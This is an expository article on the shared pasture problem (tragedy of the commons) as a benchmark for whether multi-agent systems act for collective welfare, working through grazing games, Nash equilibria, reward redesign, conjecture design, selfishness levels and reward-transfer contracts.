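# The shared pasture problem as a test of whether agents act for collective welfare

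## The shared pasture and the two kinds of reward

In the shared pasture problem, or tragedy of the commons, several herders graze animals on the same land, and each decides alone how many to keep there. An extra animal gives its owner milk or money from its sale, but it leaves less grass for the others, so every animal grows a little thinner. The owner keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the damage. If all the herders reason this way, the herds outgrow the land and everyone ends up poorer than if they had held back. Economists and ecologists have long used the story to explain overgrazing and overfishing. Computer scientists took it up in the 1990s, first as a warning about programs that share a resource and later as a test of whether artificial agents (programs that choose their own actions) can be brought to act for a group.

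### One more cow

Suppose ten herders share a pasture that is already full, and one of them considers adding a cow. The cow is worth 1 to its owner, but the grass it eats leaves each of the ten herders 0.2 worse off, a total loss of 2. The owner still gains 0.8, while the other nine lose 1.8 between them, so the group as a whole loses 1.

Now give all ten herders the same choice, to add one cow or none. Every added cow costs everybody 0.2, whoever owns it.

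| Herders who add a cow | Result for each who adds | Result for each who does not | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| 10 | −1 | – | −10 |

A herder who hasn't added a cow gains 0.8 by adding one, no matter how many others have done so. So all ten add one, and each ends up with −1, when each would have had 0 if none had.

The size of the loss matters here, and the most famous statement of the problem gets it slightly wrong. The ecologist Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, set the herder's gain from one more animal at nearly +1 and the herder's share of the damage at "only a fraction of −1". Taken literally, those figures produce no tragedy. If the total damage is 1, ten herders who each add an animal each gain 1 and lose 1, and nobody is worse off. The psychologist Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, made the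 correction in a footnote: the total loss has to exceed the gain. Dawes imagined a common that supports ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each, but only 9,900 pounds of cattle once an eleventh bull arrives. Every bull then weighs 900 pounds. The herder with two bulls has gone from 1,000 pounds to 1,800, a gain of 800, while the common as a whole has lost 100. (The other nine herders have lost 100 pounds each.)

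The loss can also be too large to create a conflict. If the owner's share of it exceeds the gain, the owner has no reason to add the animal. With a gain of *g* and a total loss of *L* split evenly among *n* herders, the herder's interest conflicts with the group's only when *L* is between *g* and *n* × *g*. In the ten-herder example, that means a loss between 1 and 10. Adding herders to the same pasture widens the range because each bears a smaller share of the loss.

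Such a conflict is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all would be better off if none did. Dawes's definition has the same two parts, but it requires the selfish choice to bring a higher reward whatever the others do. That rules out many ordinary disputes over resources, in which the best choice depends on what the others do.

### From Lloyd's cattle to shared processors

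William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, described the mechanism in lectures he printed in 1833 as *Two lectures on the checks to population*. The magazine The Land traces Hardin's theory to Lloyd's question of why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted". Lloyd answered by comparing two fields. A farmer whose own enclosed field has just enough grass gains nothing by adding cattle, because the new animals take their food from the old ones. On a common, the new animals take food from everybody's cattle, so only a small part of the loss falls on the farmer's own. Both fields have what Lloyd called a point of saturation, beyond which a prudent owner adds no more stock, but on the common owners reach it at a larger total herd.

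Hardin reused the example 135 years later, in an essay mainly about population growth, and made the ending harsher. His herders keep adding animals until the land is ruined, while Lloyd's eventually stop, though too late. Lloyd's version is closer to the mathematics, since a herder has no selfish reason to buy an animal that would itself starve. Hardin also assumed that the pasture was open to all and that the herders made no rules for it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later disputed this with evidence from real commons.

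Hardin's remedies were private property where a fence is possible and, elsewhere, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. Dawes was less sure that coercion is worthwhile, because rewards and policing both use up some of the wealth they protect, and sometimes more than the group would gain from cooperation. Dawes's example was a collective farm that pays a police agent, who could have been farming, to stop a worker from selling produce privately.

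Turner (1993) applied the problem to computing in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*. Distributed AI, which researchers now call multi-agent systems, divides work among several programs that each make their own decisions. Turner warned that such programs would face the herders' problem whenever they used a shared resource near its capacity. He discussed Hardin's remedies of privatising the resource or agreeing on mutual coercion, and added conventions as another. He also expected lessons from AI testbeds to apply to fisheries and rainforests.

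Jensen and Lesser (2002), in *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, describe a computing version of the problem. Ten agents share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between their tasks uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 units for useful work, or the 8 that each agent needs. When an eleventh agent joins, switching takes 22 units and only 78 remain. If the agents divide those equally, the newcomer gains about 7.1 units and each of the others drops from 8 to 7.1, much as the eleventh bull leaves less grass for the other ten. Jensen and Lesser also describe an opposite case, a "blessing of the commons", in which agents post their findings to a central store and each one's work helps the rest. Sharing becomes harmful when a resource has no spare capacity and each further use takes more from the others than it gives to the user.

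Social dilemmas can arise even when every agent is built to serve one overall goal, as Hogg (1995) showed in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*. Hogg studied large distributed systems whose agents act at different times on local information, which may be uncertain or out of date. The dilemmas came from conflicting incentives, as everyone expected, but also from limits on what the agents know. Hogg's cases were public-goods problems, in which everybody enjoys a benefit whether or not they helped to produce it, so they do not map exactly onto grazing. But a well-meaning herder can also overgraze a pasture if news about the state of the grass arrives a season late. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, similarly warn that present-day AI agents that are each well aligned can produce collectively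 unsafe outcomes when they share finite resources.

### Individual and collective reward

The pasture is a common-pool resource, meaning one that many can use and that each use diminishes. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) lists grazing land as one, along with fresh water, fisheries and irrigation systems.

An agent's individual reward is what it receives from its own use of the shared resource. The collective reward, or social welfare, is the sum of all the agents' individual rewards. When one of ten herders adds a cow, that herder's individual reward rises by 0.8 and the collective reward falls by 1. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) call a similar pair private utility and world utility, although their world utility can be any measure of the whole system the designer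 chooses.

Dawes avoided adding up rewards across people because it is hard to weigh a driver's convenience during a pollution alert against the discomfort of the cyclists who breathe the exhaust. His definition of a dilemma compares each person's payoffs only with that person's other payoffs. Comparing rewards across agents is not a problem in a simulated pasture, where the designer counts every reward in the same unit. But the sum still doesn't show who gets what. A pasture where one herder takes everything can have the same collective reward as one that ten herders use equally.

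An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A herder's policy might be "add a cow whenever the grass is above a certain height". Programmers can write a policy by hand or let the agent learn one through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions with good results become more likely. The agents in Perolat and colleagues' study learn this way. Each sees only part of its surroundings, learns only from its own experience, and tries to maximize its own long-run reward, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones.

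The social optimum is the set of choices that maximizes the collective reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no agent can gain by changing only its own. In the table above, the social optimum is the row where nobody adds a cow, and the only Nash equilibrium is the row where all ten agents do. Selfish agents who learn well should therefore end up in the worst row.

Governments have to use taxes and penalties to influence people who already have their own desires, but Wolpert and Tumer point out that the builder of an artificial system chooses the agents' private utilities from the start, so their whole "psychology" is open to design. They ask which individual rewards will produce a high world utility when the agents pursue them. In *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, Halmes (2013) illustrates how hard that question is with the example of an extra cow, which gives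 its owner more milk and the other farmers less.

The conflict disappears in what *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a factored system, where no agent can raise its private utility by a change that lowers the world utility. The best group behaviour in such a system is also a Nash equilibrium, so agents who reach it have no reason to leave it, and in that sense no tragedy of the commons can occur. But the agents may never reach it. A factored system can also have poorer equilibria, in which no agent can improve matters alone even though the group would do better if several agents changed course together.

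### What the pasture can measure

The shared pasture problem has an agreed answer to check against, unlike most questions about whether an agent acts for the common good. The designer knows how the grass grows and what each animal is worth, and in the simpler versions can calculate the social optimum exactly. The designer can also work out, or find by simulation, what selfish agents would do. These two figures make it possible to measure any group's shortfall. In the ten-herder illustration, the optimum is 0 and the selfish outcome is −10. A group in which four herders add a cow scores −4, so it has closed six tenths of the gap.

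A shortfall can have two very different causes, and you can't tell which from the shortfall alone. The agents may not want the group outcome, so each adds a cow for its own gain even though it understands that the pasture is deteriorating. That is a failure of motive, and the natural remedy is to change what the agents are after, for instance by changing their rewards. Or the agents may want the group outcome but not work out how to reach it. They may misjudge how fast grass grows back, or have no way of settling who should hold back this season. That is a failure of reasoning, in a broad sense that includes Hogg's missing information, and better rewards alone will not fix it.

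Dawes's review of experiments suggests that both motives and reasoning matter for people too. People often turn down the larger payoff out of altruism or conscience; Dawes thought few would take $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. But such motives have an effect only if people understand the dilemma and have some reason to believe that the others will not defect. A lack of trust can involve either kind of failure. If a herder would gladly hold back if the neighbours did, but wrongly expects them not to, the motive is decent and the failure is one of reasoning. If the neighbours really are about to overgraze, the herder's belief is correct and the fault lies with the neighbours' motives.

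Experimenters can separate the causes of overgrazing by removing one of them. If a single agent controls the whole pasture, no conflict of interest remains, so any overgrazing must come from poor reasoning or poor learning. Perolat and colleagues ran a check of this sort, in which an agent alone on a map learned nearly the best possible harvesting policy for it. Experimenters can also keep all the agents and give each one the collective reward, and if the agents still overgraze, the cause is not selfishness.

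The same caution applies to good results. Agents too unskilled to gather much will leave grass standing, and their group may look restrained as a result. A high collective reward is good evidence of concern for the group only if the agents could have taken more.

Researchers have built several versions of the pasture, each with different rules. The simplest is a game between two farmers that can be solved with pencil and paper. MASTOC is a computer model with simulated herders and cows. Commons Harvest replaces grass with apples, and its agents learn by trial and error. In the GovSim pasture, a large language model reads a text description of the situation and writes the shepherds' decisions. There are also small teaching models, such as one on the *Agent-based models* page, written for the simulation program NetLogo, in which users raise a "greediness" setting until the commons collapses.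 There is no standard dataset or leaderboard, so scores on different versions cannot be compared directly.

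## Two farmers and one pasture, solved on paper

The smallest version of the pasture has two farmers who each make one decision. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) lets each farmer graze 0 to 15 sheep. Underfed sheep sell for less, so the price of each sheep falls as the total grows. The price is √(30 − n), where n is the total number of sheep on the land. With 20 sheep, each sells for √10, or about 3.16. With 24, the price is √6, or about 2.45, and with 30 it is zero. Grazing is free, so a farmer's reward is the price multiplied by the size of that farmer's own herd.

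### Why ten each does not last

The collective reward is the price multiplied by the total number of sheep. It peaks at about 63.2, when the farmers graze 20 sheep in total. If they split the 20 equally, each grazes 10 and earns about 31.6.

Now one of them adds an eleventh sheep, and the price falls from 3.16 to 3. The new sheep brings in 3 and the farmer's other ten lose about 1.62 in total, which leaves a gain of 1.38. The neighbour's ten sheep also lose 1.62, so the group is about 0.25 worse off. The combined loss on the existing sheep, about 3.25, is between one and two times the 3 gained from the new one. With two herders, this is the range in which individual interests conflict with the group's.

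The farmer has no reason to stop at eleven. Against a neighbour with 10 sheep, the most profitable herd is 13.

| Sheep (first farmer, second farmer) | Price | First farmer earns | Second farmer earns | Collective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 3.16 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| 13, 10 | 2.65 | 34.4 | 26.5 | 60.9 |
| 13, 11 | 2.45 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| 12, 12 | 2.45 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 58.8 |
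| 15, 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Calculus gives the herd size at which each farmer stops adding sheep. If the price is *p*, each sheep added brings in about *p* and lowers the price of every sheep by about 1/(2*p*). A farmer with *a* sheep therefore stops adding when *p* = *a*/(2*p*), which is the same as *a* = 2 × (30 − total). If both farmers have herds of size *a*, then *a* = 2 × (30 − 2*a*), so *a* = 12. Herds of 12 each are a Nash equilibrium. Each farmer earns about 29.4, and together they earn 93% of the best collective reward.

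Since sheep come in whole numbers, herds of 13 and 11 are also an equilibrium. The farmers reach it if they agree to graze 10 sheep each, one breaks the agreement by moving to 13, and the other then moves to 11, the best response. The farmer who broke the agreement ends up with 31.8, slightly more than the 31.6 each would have received by keeping it, so only the other farmer is worse off than under the agreement. The equilibrium is still wasteful, because herds of 11 and 9 would give both farmers more, about 34.8 and 28.5.

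The sheep game also differs from the ten-herder example in that a farmer's best choice depends on what the neighbour does. Dawes's strict definition of a dilemma would therefore exclude it. Ignoring fractions of a sheep, a farmer's best herd is 20 minus two thirds of the neighbour's. Against a neighbour with 15 sheep, the selfish choice is 10, which is also what a fair-minded farmer would graze at the optimum. Nobody can therefore tell a farmer's motives from one herd size without knowing what the farmer expected the neighbour to do.

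### More farmers on the same grass

The formula extends to *M* farmers if herds have no cap and fractional sheep are allowed. Each farmer still stops at a herd of 2 × (30 − total). Adding the *M* herds gives total = 2*M* × (30 − total), so the equilibrium total is 60*M*/(2*M* + 1).

| Farmers | Total sheep at equilibrium | Price | Collective reward | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
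| 1 | 20 | 3.16 | 63.2 | 100% |
| 2 | 24 | 2.45 | 58.8 | 93% |
| 3 | 25.7 | 2.07 | 53.2 | 84% |
| 5 | 27.3 | 1.65 | 45.0 | 71% |
| 10 | 28.6 | 1.20 | 34.1 | 54% |
| 100 | 29.9 | 0.39 | 11.5 | 18% |

A lone farmer chooses the optimal number of sheep, because all the damage falls on the farmer's own flock. Ten farmers get only 54% of what the pasture could yield. The first few farmers add most of the extra sheep, but the sheep added later each do more harm. Going from five farmers to ten adds only 1.3 sheep but lowers the price by more than a quarter.

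The square root is only one possible price curve. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, set out a general model from the economist Robert Gibbons's 1992 textbook, with *N* farmers who graze goats on a village green. A goat costs *c* to keep and is worth *v*(*G*) when *G* goats share the grass. The value falls as *G* rises, and it falls faster and faster. A farmer with *g* goats earns *g* × [*v*(*G*) − *c*] and stops adding goats when

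*v*(*G*) + *g* × *v*′(*G*) − *c* = 0.

Here *v*′(*G*) is the change in a goat's value when one more goat arrives, a negative number. The farmer multiplies it by *g*, the farmer's own herd, and ignores what happens to everybody else's goats. Adding up this condition over all the farmers and dividing by *N* gives the equilibrium:

*v*(*G*) + (1/*N*) × *G* × *v*′(*G*) − *c* = 0.

The condition for the largest collective reward is the same except that the factor 1/*N* is missing:

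*v*(*G*) + *G* × *v*′(*G*) − *c* = 0.

The overgrazing comes entirely from that factor, which is there because the average farmer owns one *N*th of the goats and counts only one *N*th of the damage. The equilibrium herd is larger than the best one because, at the best herd size, the full damage from one more goat exactly cancels the profit on it, so a farmer who counts only part of the damage still profits from adding one. When *N* is very large, the middle term nearly vanishes, and the farmers add goats until a goat is worth no more than it costs to keep. Setting *v*(*G*) = √(30 − *G*) and *c* = 0 recovers the sheep formula.

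How much the group loses depends on the curve. *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games* (Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli, 2021) uses a resource of size 1, and a user who takes *x* earns *x* multiplied by the amount left over. The group earns the most when its members take one half in total, but *n* selfish users each take 1/(*n* + 1). Ten selfish users earn about 33% of the best collective reward, compared with 54% for the ten sheep farmers.

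Gilles and colleagues also worked out what happens when some users cooperate and the rest don't. In their example with eight users, five form a coalition, commit themselves first, and take a tenth of the resource each. The three outsiders respond by taking an eighth each. Nobody then wants to switch sides, because a member who left would earn 1/100 instead of 1/80, and an outsider who joined would earn 1/72 instead of 1/64. But the agreement raises the collective reward only from about 40% of the best possible to about 44%, and the outsiders get most of the benefit.

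### Changing the rewards

Ma and colleagues study game redesign, in which an outside designer can change what the farmers earn. This is blunter than the designs in later sections, which share rewards among herders or charge them for the harm they do. The designer picks the herd sizes it wants and rewrites the table of rewards to bring them about.

The farmers don't know the price formula and can't see each other's herds. Each learns only from its own earnings, round after round. A farmer's regret is how much less it has earned so far than it would have earned by grazing the best fixed number of sheep, chosen with hindsight, in every round. This comparison holds the neighbour's past herds fixed, although the neighbour might have reacted to a different choice. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero over time. Ma and colleagues used a standard no-regret algorithm called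 EXP3.P, which picks actions at random and gradually favours those that have done well. Its total regret after *T* rounds is at most of order √*T*, so a hundred times as many rounds bring only about ten times as much regret.

The designer wants both farmers to graze 10, so it keeps the rewards for that outcome and changes others to make 10 each farmer's best choice whatever the neighbour does. The size of the change depends on a margin, ρ, that the designer chooses. If both farmers graze 10, each still gets 31.6. If only one does, that farmer gets at least 31.6 + ρ/2 and the other gets at most 31.6 − ρ/2. If neither does, each keeps the original reward, capped at 31.6. In the original game, a farmer who moved from 10 to 13 while the neighbour stayed at 10 raised its own reward to 34.4 and cut the neighbour's to 26.5. Under the new rewards, the same move leaves the farmer with less than 31.6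 and the neighbour with more than 31.6.

Under the new table, a farmer who grazes any number other than 10 would have earned at least ρ/2 more with 10, so each such choice adds at least ρ/2 to the farmer's regret. The total regret is at most of order √*T*, so the farmer can choose another number in at most order √*T* of the *T* rounds. The same is true of the neighbour, so both farmers graze 10 in all but at most order √*T* rounds.

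The same argument limits the cost, which Ma and colleagues measure as the difference between the altered and original rewards for the herds the farmers actually graze. Neither an untriggered penalty nor a round in which both farmers graze 10 adds to the cost. Each remaining round has a limited cost, so the cumulative cost is also of order √*T*, and the average cost per round falls towards zero.

The designer needs room to move rewards both up and down. In the sheep game, the original rewards run from 0 to about 58.1, so the target of 31.6 leaves room on both sides. For targets at the edge of the range, Ma and colleagues use a second method, which changes the rewards gradually. With the same learning algorithm, the missed rounds and the cost grow like *T* to the power of three quarters, which is slower than *T* but faster than √*T*.

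Their pasture experiment, averaged over five trials for each length of play, came out as the theory predicts.

| Rounds played | Rounds in which both farmers grazed 10 | Average cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 9.4 |
| 100,000 | 77% | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 1.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 98% | 0.5 |

If each round were a yearly grazing season, the farmers would still miss the target more than half the time after ten thousand years. Programs can play that many rounds quickly, but the early rounds are still expensive. Moving from 24 sheep to 20 is worth only about 4.5 a round to the two farmers together, and in the shortest run the designer's interference averaged more than twice that. This average differs from the designer's net spending because it counts money taken from a farmer the same way as money given. Learning is slow partly because each farmer has sixteen herd sizes to try.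 In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player has two choices, the same method reached its target in 85% of the first 10,000 rounds.

Ma and colleagues showed that the designer can bring purely selfish learners to the optimum and keep them there nearly all the time. They compared their results with the theoretical limits and did not report a run in which the farmers learned under the original prices, so the experiment doesn't measure how badly these learners would have overgrazed by themselves.

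The farmers are as selfish as before. They graze 10 because 10 pays best, and if the designer restored the old prices, they would again have an incentive to change their herds. The method also works for targets unrelated to the common good. A designer could have the farmers graze 15 and 5, which gives the same collective reward but pays one of them three times as much as the other. Ma and colleagues chose equal herds for fairness, and they point out that a malicious designer could use the same mathematics to steer players into an outcome that harms them.

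Monderer and Tennenholtz's k-implementation, from 2004, also steers players by changing their payoffs. As Ma and colleagues explain in the version of their paper published in 2022, it assumes that the players already know the game, and it lets the designer add to payoffs but never subtract from them. Players who understand the new rewards can go straight to the target, so the designer may be able to promise the right rewards without paying anything. But learners have to find the target by trial and error, and the designer pays them while they do.

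### Changing what the farmers believe

*Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coordinator that leaves the rewards unchanged and gives each player a conjecture, which is a belief about how the other player's action depends on its own.

Their commons has a quantity *K* of some good, and two players take *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each player's reward is the logarithm of its own share plus the logarithm of what remains, ln(*x*ᵢ) + ln(*K* − *x*₁ − *x*₂). In equilibrium each takes *K*/3, while at the social optimum each takes *K*/4. With *K* = 12, selfish players take 4 each and leave 4. If they took 3 each they would leave 6, and both would be better off, since 3 × 6 is more than 4 × 4. (Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same way as multiplying the numbers.)

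The coordinator now has each player believe that the other will take exactly as much as it takes itself. Such a player expects that taking *x* will leave *K* − 2*x*, so its best choice is *K*/4. The same belief would work on the sheep farmers. A farmer who expects the neighbour to match its herd maximises *a* × √(30 − 2*a*) by choosing *a* = 10. The belief removes the factor 1/*N* from Gibbons's condition because each farmer counts the damage as if it owned half of a combined herd whose two halves always grew together.

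At the target, each player correctly expects the other to take *K*/4. Morri and colleagues require this accuracy, because a player who found the forecast wrong would have a reason to drop it. But the belief is wrong about what would happen if the player took a different amount. In the example with *K* = 12, a player who takes 4 while the other stays at 3 leaves 5 and gets 4 × 5 = 20, which is more than the 3 × 6 = 18 it gets by taking 3. A selfish player also wouldn't match an increase, because its best share is half of what the other leaves, which shrinks as the other takes more. One experiment would show a player that the belief is false, and the no-regret learners in Ma and colleagues' study experiment all the time. Conjecture design therefore suits players that calculate from a given model of each other and don't test it. Morri and colleagues solved their commons example by algebra, so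 there is no experiment on it to compare with the sheep results.

### What the designer has to know

Both proposals assume a well-informed designer. In game redesign, the designer knows the original reward for every combination of herds, the choices open to each farmer, and how fast the farmers' regret can grow, but doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the farmers use. The designer must also be able to raise or lower each farmer's earnings according to what both farmers do, which requires counting both herds every round.

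The coordinator in conjecture design can't change the rewards, but it needs to know how each player's reward depends on every player's action, and it has to get the players to adopt the beliefs it chooses for them. Morri and colleagues concede that players may not trust beliefs given to them by a central authority. In their alternative, the coordinator tells each player only what reward to aim for, and the player works out a suitable belief. The coordinator still needs the players' reward functions to calculate those targets, and how to choose the targets without knowing those functions remains an open problem.

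In a commons example from *Refundable Deposits* (2026), players pay deposits that they lose if anyone deviates. The accumulated money funds a reward that keeps them cooperating in the final periods.

According to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), most earlier work on steering assumed that the designer knew the players' rewards. In this paper, the designer starts without that knowledge and learns the rewards by offering money. With a single farmer, it repeatedly lowers the payment for the herd sizes the farmer chooses and raises it for the others. Over time, the average payments offset the farmer's preferences, so a herd size worth 5 less to the farmer carries a payment 5 higher. With two farmers, the designer pays one generously to keep a particular herd size while it studies the other, then moves on to the next size. On the sheep pasture, that would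 take 32 rounds of study, each lasting many seasons. Once the designer has learned the game, it can steer the players with signals and further payments.

But behaviour can reveal only how a farmer ranks its own options. Zhang and colleagues point out that a farmer's choices stay the same if its reward changes by an amount that depends only on what the others do. The harm that a neighbour's sheep do to a farmer can be such an amount, so a designer who watches only choices may miss the damage that makes the pasture a dilemma. To work out that damage, the designer needs at least one fact that the choices don't reveal, such as that a farmer with no sheep earns nothing.

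## Giving each herder a share of the group's reward

The designer in Ma and colleagues' sheep game had to rewrite the rewards for many different pairs of herds. A simpler remedy is to add some multiple of the whole group's earnings to each herder's own reward, so that each herder cares about the total. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, worked out how large that multiple has to be.

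### How much of the total to add

An agent that earns *p* in a group that earns *W* now receives *p* + α*W*. When α = 0, the agent is purely selfish, and as α grows, it gives more weight to the group's earnings. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which a social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium.

Among the ten herders with a full pasture, an extra cow gains its owner 0.8 and lowers the group's total by 1. Under the new reward, the owner's result changes by 0.8 − α, so adding the cow no longer benefits the owner once α reaches 0.8, which is the game's selfishness level. For other games, Apt and Schäfer take each change that would benefit an agent at the optimum and divide the agent's gain by the group's loss. They call this ratio the appeal factor, and α must be at least as large as the largest appeal factor.

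When the agents have a finite number of choices, the required α is finite as long as the game has an optimum that no agent would leave for another optimum. The cow game has only one optimum, so its α is finite. If herders can use any fraction of the pasture, the required α may not be finite.

### A commons where no multiple is enough

Apt and Schäfer's commons has the same rewards as the resource of size 1 in Gilles and colleagues' coalition example. If total use is *T*, a user who takes a share *s* earns *s* × (1 − *T*). The group therefore earns *T* × (1 − *T*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *T* is 1/2.

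Suppose the users have reached this optimum. At least one of them takes less than 1/2, since there are two or more users and their shares add up to 1/2. Call that user's share *a*, and suppose the user increases it by a small amount ε.

- The user's own reward rises from *a*/2 to (*a* + ε)(1/2 − ε), a gain of ε(1/2 − *a* − ε).
- The collective reward falls from 1/4 to (1/2 + ε)(1/2 − ε), a loss of ε².

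The user's new reward therefore changes by

ε(1/2 − *a* − ε) − αε² = ε × [(1/2 − *a*) − (1 + α)ε].

This is positive whenever ε is smaller than (1/2 − *a*)/(1 + α). A larger α shrinks the profitable step but never removes it. So no optimum is an equilibrium for any finite α, and the selfishness level is infinite.

For example, suppose two users each take a quarter and α = 10. If one takes 0.26 instead, its own reward rises by 0.0024 and the collective reward falls by 0.0001. Multiplied by ten, the collective loss is only 0.001, so the user still gains by taking more.

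The proof works because the collective reward is flat at its peak. The first small amount of overuse barely reduces that reward, while the user's gain is roughly proportional to the amount. But adding a whole cow reduces the collective reward by a full unit.

The users can get very close to the optimum even though the selfishness level is infinite. A user stops taking more when (1 − *T* − *s*) + α(1 − 2*T*) = 0, where *T* is the total take, *s* is the user's own take, and α is the weight on the group's reward. If *n* users take equal shares, this gives *T* = (1 + α)/(1 + 1/*n* + 2α), which approaches the optimum of 1/2 as α grows.

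| α | Total use, two users | Share of best collective reward | Total use, ten users | Share of best collective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 89% | 0.909 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.571 | 98% | 0.645 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.512 | 99.9% | 0.521 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.501 | over 99.9% | 0.502 | over 99.9% |

Total use always stays above the optimal level of 1/2, but with α = 1, ten users already recover most of the welfare they lose by acting selfishly. Apt and Schäfer conclude that no amount of sharing in the group's welfare will make these users choose a social optimum. That is true of the exact optimum, but a designer who would accept 99% of the best result can get it by making α large enough.

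The selfishness level measures how hard it is to keep agents at the optimum, and it has no fixed relation to how much they lose by leaving it. Apt and Schäfer prove this by constructing games that combine any finite level above zero with any size of loss. For example, two selfish users of the commons have an infinite selfishness level but lose only 11% of the best reward. The level for the ten cow owners is just 0.8, even though they all end up worse off than if nobody had added a cow.

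### Giving away part of the earnings

If the herders are programs, the designer can add α*W* to their rewards in the code, but with real farmers somebody has to supply the money. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose what they call reward transfer, in which the agents supply it themselves by committing in advance to give one another fixed proportions of whatever they earn.

In one example, villagers who log a shared forest sign a contract to give away part of the wood they cut, to be divided equally among the others. Each villager then gains less from felling an extra tree. Each also has a reason to keep the forest healthy, because they will receive a share of the wood that the others cut in future.

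Now let the two sheep farmers each give the other a proportion *e* of their earnings. A farmer with *a* sheep, whose neighbour has *b*, ends up with

[(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *b*] × √(30 − *a* − *b*).

The farmer keeps only part of what a new sheep brings in, and now bears part of the damage to the neighbour's flock as well. The farmer stops adding sheep when 2(1 − *e*)(30 − *a* − *b*) = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*. With equal herds, this becomes

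*a* = 60(1 − *e*) / [1 + 4(1 − *e*)].

With no transfer, the formula gives 12 sheep per farmer, as before. This falls to 11.25 if each farmer gives away a quarter of their reward, and to exactly 10, the social optimum, if each gives away half. Beyond half, the farmers care more about each other's sheep than about their own and graze too few, with only 7.5 each at three quarters.

Because the farmers can only add whole sheep, they can give away slightly less of their rewards and still avoid overgrazing. When both graze 10, an eleventh sheep raises its owner's reward by 1.38 and lowers the neighbour's by 1.62, before any sharing. If each farmer gives the other a fraction *e* of their reward, the owner keeps (1 − *e*) × 1.38 of the gain and bears *e* × 1.62 of the loss. The two amounts are equal when *e* is 1.38/(1.38 + 1.62), or about 0.46, so giving away 46% is enough to keep both farmers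 at 10.

When both farmers keep to 10, the transfers cancel out. At 46%, each hands over about 14.5 and receives the same amount back. The contract changes what a farmer would get by grazing more. Without it, a farmer who moves from 10 to 13 raises their own payoff from 31.6 to 34.4. If the farmers share everything equally, the same move lowers both payoffs to 30.4.

### Why the two results agree

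Adding the group's total reward to each herder's own fails to reach the optimum in Apt and Schäfer's commons, but the sheep game reaches it exactly when each herder gives away half its reward. The difference comes from the weight each herder puts on its own reward, not from the shape of the pastures, since both have a flat peak.

The collective reward *W* includes the agent's own reward *p*, so an agent that receives *p* + α*W* counts its own reward 1 + α times and everyone else's α times. The ratio is 2 to 1 when α = 1 and 1.1 to 1 when α = 10, but no finite α makes the two weights equal. If two agents each give the other a fraction *e* of their reward, the weights are 1 − *e* and *e*, which are equal when *e* is one half. Both agents then do best when their total reward is as large as possible.

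For two agents, each α corresponds to a transfer with the same ratio of weights, *e* = α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1, they behave as if each had given away a third of its reward, and with α = 10, 48%. An infinite selfishness level corresponds to a transfer of exactly one half. In the sheep game, both the α and the transfer needed to hold the farmers at 10 depend on the smallest change a farmer can make to a herd.

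| Smallest possible change | α needed | Proportion each must give away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sheep | 2.3 | 41% |
| 1 sheep | 5.6 | 46% |
| Half a sheep | 12.3 | 48% |
| A tenth of a sheep | 66 | 49.6% |
| Any fraction | no finite α | 50% |

The right-hand column is a better guide to how much the farmers would have to change. Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level doesn't account for where the additional reward comes from. Apt and Schäfer partly answer this by dividing each new reward by 1 + α*n*, which keeps the agents' incentives the same and makes the rewards sum to what the group earned.

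With more herders, equal weights require larger transfers. If *n* agents each keep a proportion *s* of their reward and divide the rest equally among the others, the weights are equal when *s* is 1/*n*. Ten farmers who can each use any fraction of a pasture would therefore each have to give away nine tenths of their earnings. The symmetrical self-interest level, as Willis and colleagues call it, is the largest proportion that agents can keep while still resolving the dilemma. It lies between 1/*n* and 1, and is 0.2 in the cow example. For trained agents it has to be found by experiment, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) puts it between 0.29 and 0.33 for the apple-picking game Commons Harvest.

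Willis and colleagues also consider contracts that give different neighbours different shares of a player's reward. In one of their games, each player can give up 1 to bring a single neighbour 3. Ten players could keep only a quarter of their rewards if they shared the rest equally with everybody. If each shared only with the neighbour whose choice affects it, they could keep three quarters, even with a thousand players. Such contracts could help on a long strip of grazing where cattle stay near home and mostly damage the land next door, but they don't help on a pasture where every animal harms all the herders equally.

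Equal sharing gives the farmers the same goal, but they can still fail to coordinate. Once each farmer receives half the total reward, they don't care who owns the 20 sheep, so herds of 15 and 5 are as much an equilibrium as 10 and 10. A farmer who expects the neighbour to graze 15 will graze 5. If both expect 15, they graze only 10 sheep between them, which is fewer than is best for either of them.

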